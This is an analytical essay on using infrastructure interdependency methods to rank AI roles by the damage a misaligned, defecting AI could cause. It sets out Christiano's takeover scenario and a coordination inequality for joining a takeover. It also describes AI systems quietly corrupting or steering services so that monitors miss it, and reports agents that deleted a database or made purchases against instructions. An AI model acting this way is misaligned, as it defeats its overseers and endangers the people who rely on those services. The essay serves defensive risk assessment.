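# Ranking the roles AI systems hold with critical infrastructure interdependency analysis

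## The question and the tools borrowed to answer it

Critical infrastructure interdependency analysis is a group of methods for working out how the failure of one essential service, such as electricity or the telephone network, affects the others. Engineers and economists developed these methods to plan for accidents, natural disasters and attacks. Businesses, governments and armed forces are giving AI systems work that people used to do, and some researchers worry that many of these systems could fail, or turn against the people they work for, at about the same time. Some of the jobs AI systems hold would then matter far more than others, and the same methods may help rank them.

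An AI role is a task that an AI system performs inside an organisation, together with the authority and access it has for that task. Ranking AI roles means ordering them by how much harm the system could do, or how much control it could gain, if it turned against its operators. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which about three quarters of British financial firms already used AI. Most of the uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous.

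### Christiano's argument

The best-known version of this worry is in *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). He described a world that already relied on AI almost everywhere, and thought that catastrophe would probably not come from a single malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described such a world in more detail. In that world, AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight a war if one came. They also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because people cannot keep up.

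In his story, some of these systems seek influence. Training does not easily remove them, because scoring well in training is a way for them to gain a wider role. Early on they make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources when someone tries to shut it down. People fix the small failures and keep automating until society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

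Christiano thinks AI systems' incentives change once people can no longer undo a takeover, even if the systems' aims stay the same. Before then, a system that attempts a takeover loses its position, so even one with bad aims does best by behaving well. Afterwards, a system may expect more influence following a catastrophe than it would get by continuing to cooperate. He expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems misbehave, the disturbance grows, and other systems start to fail because they face conditions unlike any in their training, while frightened people make things worse. The breakdown could also happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that nothing happens.

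On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back, because almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose it, and most of them would be AI systems.

Hardly any step of this argument is settled. In 2023 Christiano called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put their probability at "tens of percent" rather than very likely. He does not claim to know how often training would produce influence-seekers. One cause for worry is that many different goals give a system reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, and the system might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is capable enough to gain anything by pretending.

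The change in incentives is also in dispute, and a small inequality (not Christiano's own) helps to show why. Suppose a system values its present position at V, a successful takeover at W, and a failed attempt at nothing. Joining a takeover pays only if

p × W > V

where p is the chance that enough other systems join for the attempt to succeed. As long as people can reverse any takeover, p is close to zero. After that it depends mainly on what the other systems do. With W at 40 and V at 10, a system joins once p passes 0.25, and each system that joins raises p for the rest. Christiano compares the situation to a revolt or a coup, which has two stable states: nobody moves because nobody else is moving, or everybody does.

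Readers of the essay objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose. If V rises to 30, the threshold becomes 0.75, so the best-placed systems would have reason to police the others. Similarly, every head of government could launch a coup on the same day, but nobody plans for it. Others replied that in China's warlord era, many commanders seized territory without a binding pact. A system that expects people to take back its influence later will also value its present position less. The objection makes correlated failure seem less automatic than the essay suggests, but does not rule it out.

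Whether the systems would fail at the same time depends partly on how alike they are. Dung and Mai (2025) make the related point that combining several imperfect alignment techniques protects people only to the extent that the techniques fail under different conditions. If many developers rely on the same few techniques, systems that look unrelated could share the same weakness.

Smaller failures might give warning first. Christiano thought in 2023 that if the problem was real, laboratories would very probably be able to demonstrate it. But he feared that developers would respond by training systems not to repeat the particular bad behavior, and that some systems would learn to attempt only actions too big to correct.

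The last disputed step is the claim that society could not recover. The essay leaves open whether AI systems would have to control armed forces or only basic services for that to be true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any realistic way back as separate claims, each needing its own support. People might be able to rebuild even after an enormous failure.

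A ranking of AI roles can compare what would follow if a system in each role turned against people, without settling how likely that is. At the 2023 talk, an audience member pointed out that losing the power grid would already kill a large share of humanity. Christiano more or less agreed, and replied that the striking claim was that AI systems might want to take over. Infrastructure tools may help a good deal in tracing what depends on what, though they can't help determine what AI systems might want.

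### Defection and leverage

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that if developers train human-level systems the way they train current ones, those systems could learn such aims and pursue them by seeking power. A misaligned AI defects when it uses its role against the people it works for. Defection is correlated when many AI systems defect at about the same time, either through a shared cause or by coordination. A role's leverage is how much harm a defecting system could do, or how much control it could gain, in that role.

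Christiano's "correlated automation failure" is a cascade in which some systems defect and others merely break. The two may look the same from outside until somebody tries to repair the damage, which only the defecting systems would resist.

A defecting AI system could use its role in three ways. One is to stop working. If a system that plans deliveries for a supermarket chain did this, everyone would know within hours, and the lorries would stand idle until staff drew up routes by hand.

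It could instead corrupt the service quietly, by producing plans that look normal but get slightly worse every week. Shelby calls an accidental version of this "silent degradation". In his example, a bank moves into a new group of customers, and its credit model still scores every application on time while the scores become steadily less accurate. Monitors that check only whether the service is running report no fault. A system hiding its errors on purpose would presumably be even harder to catch.

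Or the planning system could steer. The shelves stay full, but contracts drift towards suppliers whose managers favour giving the system more authority.

Infrastructure tools mostly measure lost output, so they are best at measuring the effects of stopping. Corruption also reduces output, but slowly and in amounts that are hard to see. Steering may not reduce output at all, so control needs a separate measure from disruption.

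### Services that need one another

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose disruption would seriously damage public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. The usual examples are energy, water, transport, communications, health care and finance, and governments keep official lists of vital sectors.

A dependency is a one-way link. A bakery needs electricity for its ovens, but the power company doesn't need the bakery. An interdependency runs both ways, as when a waterworks needs electricity for its pumps and many power stations need water for cooling. The two can also depend on each other indirectly, through other services.

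A cascade is a failure that spreads along such links. *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures* (Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues, 2016) describes a case from Rome in 2004. A burst pipe flooded a telecommunications site and knocked out its main power supply, and the water kept the backup generators from starting. The airport had to close check-in, ticketing and baggage services. Banks and post offices had delays, and the electricity distributor could no longer monitor or control its network remotely.

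In a common-cause failure, several services fail together without one bringing down the next, as when a storm cuts power lines and floods a railway. A rough test is whether the other services can recover once engineers repair the first. They usually can in a cascade, but after a common-cause failure each needs its own repair. The distinction matters for AI because a shared model (one AI model, or a family of closely related models, that fills several roles) could make services fail together even if no infrastructure map shows a connection between them.

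Stergiopoulos and colleagues also define an escalating failure, in which trouble in one service worsens an unrelated disruption in another or slows its repair. They cite a finding, based on failures reported in the news media, that cascades happen more often than people expect but rarely reach a service four or five links away. Most cascades began in energy or in information and communications technology, which serve many sectors directly. If AI roles follow the same pattern, the number of services that rely directly on a role may matter more than the length of the dependency chains that start from it.

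### Four kinds of dependency

Most later work on the subject goes back to Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. They pointed in particular to two recent events, the 1998 failure of the telecommunications satellite Galaxy 4, which left many American hospitals unable to page their doctors, and a later, prolonged power crisis in California. The handbook chapter *System and Sector Interdependencies* recalls an earlier warning from a US commission that links between infrastructures could go unrecognised until a major failure exposed them.

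In the passages that Penn State World Campus reprints for its students, the three researchers distinguish four kinds of link:

- Physical: one infrastructure needs the material output of another. A railway carries coal to a power station, and the power station supplies electricity to the railway.
- Cyber: an infrastructure needs information that arrives over communication networks. Electricity grids and railways both rely on computerised control.
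- Geographic: infrastructures stand close enough together for one local event to hit them all. A power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same road bridge.
- Logical: one infrastructure affects another by some other route, often through human decisions. Petrol is cheap, more families drive off on holiday, and the motorways clog.

The geographic kind differs from the others because it involves no dependency under the definitions above. The bridge's traffic and the cable don't affect each other, but both are exposed to common-cause failure. A shared AI model creates much the same exposure as the bridge, although the services that use it may be hundreds of miles apart.

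An AI role will mostly appear as a cyber or a logical link, because its output is information, often a decision about what to buy, whom to pay or which repair comes first. Analysts know least about logical links. Petit and Lewis, in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, complain that the category has become a catch-all for "human factors" and that assessments rarely include it. They trace logical links to management work such as procurement, finance, staffing and continuity planning. Companies can give much of that work to AI systems, so existing dependency maps may have the least detail where the AI roles are. An Argonne National Laboratory report, *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies*, still uses the four classes, and distinguishes what a service needs from outside, what it needs internally and what others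 need from it.

### What a ranking is for

A ranking is most useful to people who decide how much to rely on AI systems and cannot protect every role equally. An operator, for example, has to choose where to keep staff who can do the work by hand. Shelby argues that a fallback that exists only on paper, without people and practice behind it, "is not a control". He describes a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions while a staffed contact centre stands ready to take over. The arrangement is no longer sound if the firm shrinks the contact centre to save money.

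Security designers have to decide how much authority and access each AI system gets. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of advanced AI in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, recommends narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval for some actions and a way to undo changes. These measures take time and money, and a ranking would help designers decide where to apply them first.

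Regulators can see how many firms depend on the same supplier, which no single firm can. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the financial system, and the regulators then supervise it. A ranking could help the Treasury choose which companies to designate and help AI developers decide which deployments to monitor most closely. It would also be a list of weak points, which is a good reason to publish it by sector and type of role, without naming facilities.

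Nobody seems to have published a ranking of AI roles that uses interdependency analysis. This conclusion is based on only two queries of a preprint archive in late 2026, so government, consultancy or news publications may contain one.

Shelby comes closest, sorting a firm's AI systems into four tiers by how critical they are to an important service and how easily the firm could replace them or manage without them. A machine-learning model that monitors a payments firm's transactions is in the top tier if the firm has scrapped its old rule-based system. A customer assistant with a contact centre behind it is in the second. He then adds up each supplier's importance across all the services it supports, because a supplier can matter a great deal even when no single use of it does. But the tiers are broad and qualitative, and they cover accidental failure inside one firm. An office assistant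 that few services need, but that can read and send everyone's messages, would rank near the bottom, even though that role might be very useful to a defecting system.

Sienicki and Sienicki assign no scores. Thapa and colleagues offer a framework for how risk arises and spreads, and their count of the literature helps explain why rankings are missing. Of the 226 sources they kept, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack and defence and only 23 with failures spreading from one system to another. Traditional interdependency models, they also warn, do not capture shared models, links that exist only in software, or decisions too fast for people to follow, so any analysis that borrows these tools has the same gaps.

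The work itself goes in five steps:

1. Choose the services to examine, since no one can map a whole economy.
2. List the AI roles inside each service, with the authority and access each one carries.
3. Map the dependencies, both of services on AI roles and of services on one another.
4. Estimate the losses if a role, or a group of roles, stopped or went wrong, including how long recovery would take.
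5. Test the resulting order against real outages and against changes in the assumptions. If a small change in a guessed number reverses the top two roles, the analyst should report a tie.

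## Choosing which services to examine: lifeline and critical-function lists

Governments have spent decades deciding which parts of their economies are vital, so an analyst ranking AI roles can start from their lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, traces the idea to British and American military theorists between the world wars, who hoped that bombing a few key industries would win a war with less effort. In the Second World War, Allied planners persistently struggled to identify those industries, and the Axis economies often adapted even when the bombers hit their targets. Analysts ranking AI roles may have similar trouble.

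### Sectors and lifelines

A 2001 American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Officials sort it into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, finance, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear materials, transport, and water. Each sector has a lead federal agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates the effort. The 16 sectors were still in place in March 2026, but the divisions are partly a matter of convenience. At the start of 2013 there were 18, including one for national monuments.

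CISA treats energy, water, transport and communications as lifelines because losing any one of them would directly affect many other sectors, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). This fits the finding that most recorded cascades began in energy or in information and communications technology.

The lifelines are an easy first filter to apply, and few people would dispute them. But a sector is very broad. Transport includes airlines, pipelines and city buses, and an AI system that draws up bus timetables has little in common with one that directs aircraft. The lifelines also leave out finance, although few businesses could last long without a way to pay each other.

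### Thresholds for harm

DHS first tried to list individual assets. Its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations separately. An inventory of AI roles could be just as inconsistent if one bank listed "customer service" as a role and another listed every chatbot.

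The National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, which DHS started in 2006, keeps a much shorter, classified list. An earlier audit, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), sets out the rules. State and federal officials nominate an asset, or a group of connected assets, and describe a realistic scenario in which the country loses it. The scenario has to cross a minimum threshold in at least two of four categories:

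- prompt deaths, which leaves out injuries and later illness
- economic cost, direct and indirect, in the first year
- a long evacuation of a substantial part of a city
- severe damage to the country's national security capabilities

Level 1 entries meet higher thresholds, comparable to the consequences of Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nearly all entries are Level 2. DHS does not publish the exact thresholds, so outsiders can't reproduce the classification.

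In 2009 DHS stopped choosing Level 2 entries mainly by capacity, such as how many passengers a transit system carried, and began choosing them by consequences. The list shrank from more than 3,000 entries in fiscal year 2009 to fewer than 2,000 in 2011. Energy's share fell from 18.3% to 2.7%, while the defence industry's rose from 8.3% to 20.4%. The energy system can't have changed that much in two years, so most of energy's drop presumably came from the new measure, which should worry anyone who builds a ranking.

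DHS soon had to make exceptions as well. Its officials pointed out that a collapse of the financial system would fail the two-category rule because it would cause few prompt deaths and no mass evacuations. From 2010, an asset could qualify as Level 2 on economic harm alone if that harm reached the Level 1 threshold. An AI role that moves money would probably need the same exception.

By 2022, nine of the 12 CISA officials and all ten infrastructure stakeholders whom GAO interviewed questioned the list's relevance and usefulness. One CISA adviser called the estimates of consequences "a total guess". No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had submitted updates in any year since fiscal 2017. The list held 1,404 entries in May 2021, only 38 more than in fiscal 2018, although states had nominated 421 in the meantime.

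GAO warns that its interviews do not represent everyone, but some of the complaints are specific enough to be useful anyway. Water officials found the list no help in preparing for a major hurricane in 2017, because it did not account for dependencies. A hospital might be on it while the water system that kept the hospital open was not. CISA officials said the nomination process also had no way to record a flaw common to many assets. Losing one large transformer might not meet any threshold, but an attacker who exploited the same flaw in many transformers at once could cause national effects. A shared AI model raises the same difficulty, because no single hospital's scheduling assistant would qualify even if the same model did the scheduling in a thousand hospitals.

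A senior CISA official defended the programme, saying it had taught the agency a good deal about what happens when particular assets fail, and staff still consulted the list to see which assets lay in a hurricane's path. The law requires DHS to keep the list, and federal grants to states depend partly on it, which gives states a reason to nominate borderline assets. The Congressional Research Service still described the programme as current in March 2026.

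### From assets to functions

In 2019 CISA took a different approach and published a list of 55 functions that government and business have to keep performing. *National Critical Functions* groups them under four headings: connect (nine functions, such as internet routing), distribute (nine, such as moving cargo by rail), manage (24, such as conducting elections) and supply (13, such as supplying water). A function is the same whoever performs it and whatever equipment they use.

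According to the Congressional Research Service, officials using the asset approach find the most critical assets and protect them, while officials using the function approach try to make each asset less critical, for example by adding spare capacity or planning for its loss. Someone worried about defection would want both. Limiting an AI system's access protects the role, and keeping people who can do the work by hand makes the role less critical.

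CISA counts a function as critical if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect, whereas the 2001 law mentions only incapacity and destruction. So the newer definition covers a defecting AI system that corrupts a service as well as one that stops it, but it doesn't obviously cover steering.

Analysts can also use CISA's method to locate AI roles within a critical function. The agency breaks each function into subfunctions, then into the systems that carry them out, and finally into physical assets. "Supply water" becomes public water systems and then treatment plants. By October 2021, CISA had divided all 55 functions into subfunctions. An AI system is unlikely to hold "supply water" as a role, but it might well hold a task two levels down, such as planning maintenance.

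The list has weaknesses as a filter. CISA did not rank the functions, although the research organisation RAND has since ranked them by economic loss. Some functions are extremely broad, such as "Operate Government". Many cut across sectors. All 16 sectors protect sensitive information, for example, and 14 manage hazardous materials. Most of the people GAO interviewed for its 2022 audit were not involved in the framework, had not heard of it or did not understand its purpose.

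Its future is also uncertain. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed cutting the budget line that supports the centre behind the functions from about $134 million to $36 million. Congress had not settled CISA's budget by March 2026.

### Organisations and their suppliers

A presidential memorandum of April 2024, known as NSM-22, added a list of organisations by telling CISA to identify "systemically important entities", meaning organisations that own, operate or control infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause cascading harm of national importance. It did not specify how to find them. The idea suits AI roles fairly well because an organisation grants an AI system its authority and can take it away. An analyst with such a list would at least know which organisations to ask about those roles.

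The future of this scheme has been uncertain since March 2025, when President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum, a new national resilience strategy and a national risk register, all due by the end of that year. As of February 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no public copy of the strategy or the register and did not know whether the review's recommendations had reached the president. Also in March 2025, DHS ended the arrangement that let officials and companies discuss infrastructure risks in confidence, and closed its AI Safety and Security Board. The White House later left CISA out of its AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, that this could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators.

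The European Union has gone further, at least in finance. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use those registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would hurt financial services
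- how important its customers are
- how much those customers rely on it for critical work
- how easily they could switch to somebody else

In November 2025 the authorities named the first 19 suppliers, mostly cloud, data, telecoms and IT services companies. They have to update the list every year.

No specialist AI developer was among the 19. A bank that reaches an AI model through a cloud company may record the model's developer only as a subcontractor, if at all. Even so, the European approach, unlike the American lists, starts from records of which firms use which suppliers and takes into account how hard a supplier would be to replace. It can also identify a supplier that no single bank considers vital, so it handles the problem of the thousand hospitals better than the American list of assets does.

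### A short list for life safety

Fifty-five functions are too many to examine closely. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is trying to cut the number down because it expects AI to make cyberattacks on small utilities, hospitals and similar operators more common. Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) began on 3 September with a starting list of functions that directly keep people alive and safe:

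- generating, transmitting and distributing electricity
- supplying water and managing wastewater
- providing medical care and keeping medical records available
- public safety
- preparing for and managing emergencies
- producing food for people and animals
- moving cargo and passengers by rail
- moving materials by pipeline
- fixed-line networks and internet access

That makes 14 of CISA's 55 functions. A working group is now checking the choice by considering how much harm each disruption would do, how the harm would spread to other functions, which functions are most vulnerable, and which have the least money and staff. It plans to publish a list of the worst single disruptions and a map of which functions depend on which. Its findings will follow the project's end on 10 December 2026, so the starting list is the main result so far.

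The list looks sensible for its own purpose, although the institute doesn't explain why it includes rail but not road, or fixed lines but not mobile networks. It is less suited to ranking AI roles. It gives priority to operators that are short of money and expertise, and the institute thinks these operators are unlikely to use AI to defend themselves. If they are also slow to adopt AI for other work, the list may favour services in which AI systems hold the least authority. It also omits payments, information technology and law enforcement, through which a defecting system might gain control without endangering anyone's life at first.

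However, the institute also proposes that operators practise a "Day Without Internet", running everything by hand, and this idea carries over well. A similar day without AI systems would show which services people can still run.

### Whether AI should be a sector

AI itself is not one of the 16 sectors. In 2021 CISA proposed a test for adding a new one, with four parts:

1. The sector groups together assets, systems or networks that do the same kinds of work for government, business or the public.
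2. Disrupting it would have debilitating effects on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
4. The sector would benefit in a meaningful way from the coordination that comes with designation.

*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that AI qualifies as a critical infrastructure sector. The group defines the sector as the developers of AI models, the data centres that run them, the makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver AI services to customers. It thinks disruption would be debilitating because a handful of companies build the models everyone else uses, partly from the same training data, so one flaw could spread to everything built on them. It also argues that no authority governs AI's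 risks on the scale needed. On coordination, it says that each company protects its own systems, but "that protection stops at the firm's perimeter".

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the group wants CISA to lead the new sector, and that designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services and tools. But choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

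A more basic objection draws on two earlier candidates, space and the bioeconomy. CISA proposed evaluating both under the same test, but the 2024 memorandum added neither. Officials said space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made no sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. ARI replies that other agencies already regulated space, while AI has no comparable regulator. It also argues that AI faces unusual threats, such as poisoned training data and theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

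The second reply seems reasonable. The first is weaker, because much of the group's own evidence shows AI being used in drug regulation, banking, electricity grids and the armed forces. That is very close to what the officials said about space.

Designation would only partly help rank AI roles. The proposed sector contains organisations whose main purpose is to build and run AI. A bank's loan-approval system would remain in the finance sector, so officials would be watching the shared model and its developer but not most of the roles the model fills. The proposal is also mainly about outsiders who attack or steal AI systems. Designation might still give the government its first good map of which companies' models support which sectors.

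### What the lists leave out

All these schemes rate the harm that losing a service or a supplier would cause. Apart from the European one, which looks at suppliers, they record almost nothing about who or what does the work. If a power company replaced most of its control-room staff with AI systems, its entry on an asset list would stay the same, because a blackout would do as much harm as before. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, expect such changes to become common. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid and protecting communications networks, and that as it displaces workers, people will have fewer chances to step in.

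An example with invented figures shows how this can reverse a ranking. Losing service A would cause 100 units of harm a day, and AI systems make a tenth of its decisions. Losing service B would cause 40 units a day, and AI systems make nearly all of its decisions. Ranking by harm alone puts A first, but multiplying harm by the share of decisions puts B first, with a score of nearly 40 against 10 for A. The multiplication is crude, since one decision can matter more than a thousand others, but it is probably a better guide than harm alone to what a defecting system could do.

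The thresholds also miss slow harm. An AI system that made medical advice slightly worse for years could kill many people without causing the prompt deaths that the prioritization programme counts. CISA has turned down nominations partly because states had not shown that the deaths would be prompt.

Some functions, most clearly AI development, hardly appear on these lists. The nearest entries among CISA's 55 functions are "Research and Development" and "Provide Information Technology Products and Services", and neither is on the life-safety list. That is fair by the usual measures, because the power would stay on if an AI company's research stopped for a month. But AI systems that help write, train and test the next models could influence every role those models go on to fill. That influence might be greater than that of any system in a power station, and it would come entirely from corrupting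 or steering the development work.

The 55 functions also leave out military command, although they include material and operational support to defence. One reason may be that military and intelligence systems come under separate rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) puts the director of the National Security Agency in charge of assessing the security of these systems and gives CISA an advisory role at most. Each agency must keep an inventory of them, but a count is enough to meet the requirement, and a count would not show what any AI system among them is allowed to do. An analyst outside government will therefore have to discuss military roles in general terms.

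Law enforcement and government operations are among the 55 critical functions but not among the lifelines. They deserve a higher place in a ranking of AI roles, because people would rely on both to deal with a defection anywhere else. National lists also cover only one country, while an AI developer or a maker of advanced chips may serve half the world.

### Five services for an invented economy

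Analysts can use the lists as a filter. In an invented island country, for example, they have time to examine five services. They start with the four lifelines and add payments from CISA's list of functions, because every business on the island uses them. They then consider AI services and military command, which the lists cover poorly, and ask how much of each service AI systems run.

| Service | Lifeline | Among CISA's 55 | On the life-safety list | Work done by AI systems (invented) | Decision |
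|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most balancing of supply and demand | Keep |
| Water | Yes | Yes | Yes | About half of monitoring and planning | Keep |
| Communications | Yes | Yes | In part | Most network management | Keep |
| Road freight | Yes | Yes | No | Very little | Drop |
| Payments | No | Yes | No | Nearly all fraud checks | Keep |
| AI services | No | Only indirectly | No | Running and updating the models that the other services use | Add |
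| Military command | No | No | No | Some planning | Treat separately |

The analysts drop road freight from the list, although it is a lifeline, because people on the island still drive the lorries and plan the routes. They put AI services in its place, and would return road freight to the list if the haulage companies automated. They also leave military command out of the five because the other services do not need its output from day to day, so a map of dependencies would make it look harmless. They record it as a role that could give a defecting system control, and leave it for a separate measure.

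## Listing AI roles and mapping what depends on them

Once analysts have chosen the services to examine, they list the AI roles inside each one and map which services depend on which others. Most of the work is asking operators detailed questions, so it helps to decide beforehand what counts as one role and what to record about it.

### Why the role is the unit

A sector is too broad to rank, because one organisation can use AI for work of very different importance. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compare two AI systems in the same armed forces: one that scans and transcribes archive documents, and one that is part of a targeting system. Only the targeting system is in what they call a high-stakes context, where a malfunction could do severe harm and people would have little time to stop it from spreading.

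Ranking AI models has the opposite problem. The same model might do both jobs, and a single score could not describe both. Researchers also can't yet read a model's danger off its abilities. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which capabilities an AI system would need to escape human control, what smaller skills make up each capability, or how strong each would have to be. They therefore concentrate on a model's surroundings, which an organisation can see and change today:

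- deployment context: what the system is for, and where it does that work
- affordances: the tools and resources through which it could affect the world
- permissions: what it has authorisation to do with them

To post on a social media site, an AI system needs both access to the site and permission to publish. A system may have only one of the two, such as access that lets it read posts but no permission to publish any.

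For a ranking that assumes defection, an analyst has to check what enforces each permission. A limit on posting is real if software blocks the system from doing it, but if the only barrier is a line in the system's instructions, the analyst should record posting as something the system can do. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted a whole database after being told not to change the code. OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. In both cases the instruction didn't stop the system, though neither case did much damage or necessarily involved hidden aims.

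*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) arrives at a similar unit of analysis from personnel security. An insider is somebody who has authorised access and uses it in a way that does harm, deliberately or not. Past cases show how much the harm depends on the post. An engineer who ran San Francisco's fibre-optic network denied the city administrative control over parts of it, and a senior FBI official passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state, but neither man could have done what the other did.

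AI insiders differ from human ones more than Pistillo and colleagues suggest when they call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". Copies of one model can hold thousands of posts, while an employee holds one. An employer can also put an AI system through the same staged temptation many times, as they recommend, which isn't possible with a person. Most of their evidence of sabotage, blackmail and similar behaviour comes from research settings, and they accept that deployed systems may not behave the same way. The comparison is still useful for a ranking, because an insider assessment can start from access without first settling anyone's motives. However, most American insider-threat rules define an insider as a person, so the offices that already track who has access to what may have no entries for AI systems.

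Analysts still need a rule for separating one role from the next. One workable rule is to group tasks into a single role if a manager would withdraw the permissions for them together. Under this rule, an office assistant that drafts letters and pays invoices holds two roles, because the firm could stop it from paying invoices and still let it draft letters.

### Four facts to record

The first fact about each role is what the system may do without a person's approval. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system must wait for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts while somebody watches and can interrupt. With a human out of the loop, it acts within preset limits and nobody routinely takes part. With a human in command, people set the goals, the limits and the point at which the system must refer a decision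 to them.

The last arrangement can be combined with any of the others, so an analyst can record the limits separately. The main difference is between waiting for approval and acting under supervision. A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong and react in time, and a defecting system would presumably try to prevent both.

Approval can also become a formality. Thapa and colleagues imagine an electricity company whose AI assistant, working from corrupted information, recommends an unsafe step that looks like normal procedure. The operator, who is short of time, tired of alerts and missing some of the relevant information, accepts it, even though the assistant's formal role is only to advise. Analysts can ask how often staff reject recommendations and how long they spend on each. If staff approve 998 out of 1,000 within a few seconds each, the recommendations may be good, but probably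 no one is checking them, and the AI's role should be classed as acting rather than advising.

The second fact is the share of the service the role touches, which requires two numbers, the share the system handles and the share that would stop if the system failed. A fraud-checking system may examine every payment a bank makes, but if the bank lets small payments through when the system is down, an outage would stop only the larger ones. The smaller share is the right one for estimating the effect of an outage. For corruption or steering, the larger share is a better guide, since a system that sees every payment could quietly favour some customers over others.

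The third item in each entry is the model that runs the role, along with who supplies it and who can change it. Thapa and colleagues count much more than the model as part of an AI supply chain, including the documents a system consults, the software libraries around it, the cloud company and the channels through which updates arrive. An entry such as "assistant, bought from a vendor" omits nearly all of this. Two vendors may sell products built on the same model, so roles that rely on different vendors could still fail together.

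The fourth fact is whether and how people can undo the system's actions. A shop may refund an unwanted purchase, and engineers can restore a deleted database if they have a backup, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. The record should include who can reverse each kind of action and whether the AI system has any control over the means of reversing it, because a backup protects little if the same system manages it.

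Stix and colleagues suggest going through a system's tools instead of its job description, which is a poor source for this because it covers only what the system is supposed to do. For each tool, they suggest asking whether the task requires it and what else it would make possible. A system that needs an email account to send delivery notices can also use it to write to anyone. One that can create cloud accounts can give itself more computing power.

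### What AI systems do in vital services

The most detailed recent evidence concerns the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the military's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and AI models now run on classified networks. Most of the uses they list are advisory. AI systems help analyse intelligence and plan operations, and the National Security Agency reportedly uses them to look for weaknesses in computer systems. AI also reportedly identifies and prioritises targets during live operations. This role is still advisory if an officer makes the decision, though an officer with very little time may do little more than confirm the AI's recommendation.

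The actions an AI system can take are harder to document. Military staff can build their own AI agents on GenAI.mil, and those agents are authorised to work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. This could mean reading the data, changing it or sending it elsewhere. The number of users doesn't show which of these the agents are allowed to do, though their place in a ranking would depend heavily on it.

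The most visible AI roles in civilian services involve robots and vehicles. Sharma and Pursiainen describe drones that inspect transmission towers, self-driving vehicles and ships, and delivery robots in hospitals. An inspection drone flies itself but produces a report, so its role is mostly advisory in the ranking, whereas a self-driving lorry carries out the delivery itself. Sharma and Pursiainen also consider balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds suitable for full automation, because people are too slow to do it. But they mainly recommend how much oversight each kind of work should have, so their examples don't show how common each arrangement is.

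Much other use is older and less visible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a 2024 workshop that infrastructure companies had used AI for years to spot anomalies and detect cyberattacks. The newer uses were customer chatbots, faster code writing and agents that carry out instructions. CSET also reported that money, data and expertise vary greatly between companies, even within one sector. An analyst who interviews only the largest utilities will therefore probably overstate how much AI the whole sector uses.

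For finance, the 2024 British survey of the autonomy of firms' AI systems comes closer to a count, but it leaves out how much money each system could move or block. Pendleton and colleagues observe that a failed AI model at a bank might send someone a needless fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility might cut off the power or water. This comparison is fair for ordinary accidents, but a fraud checker that defected could refuse payments across the country. Its rank should therefore depend on what its permissions allow, not on its usual mistakes.

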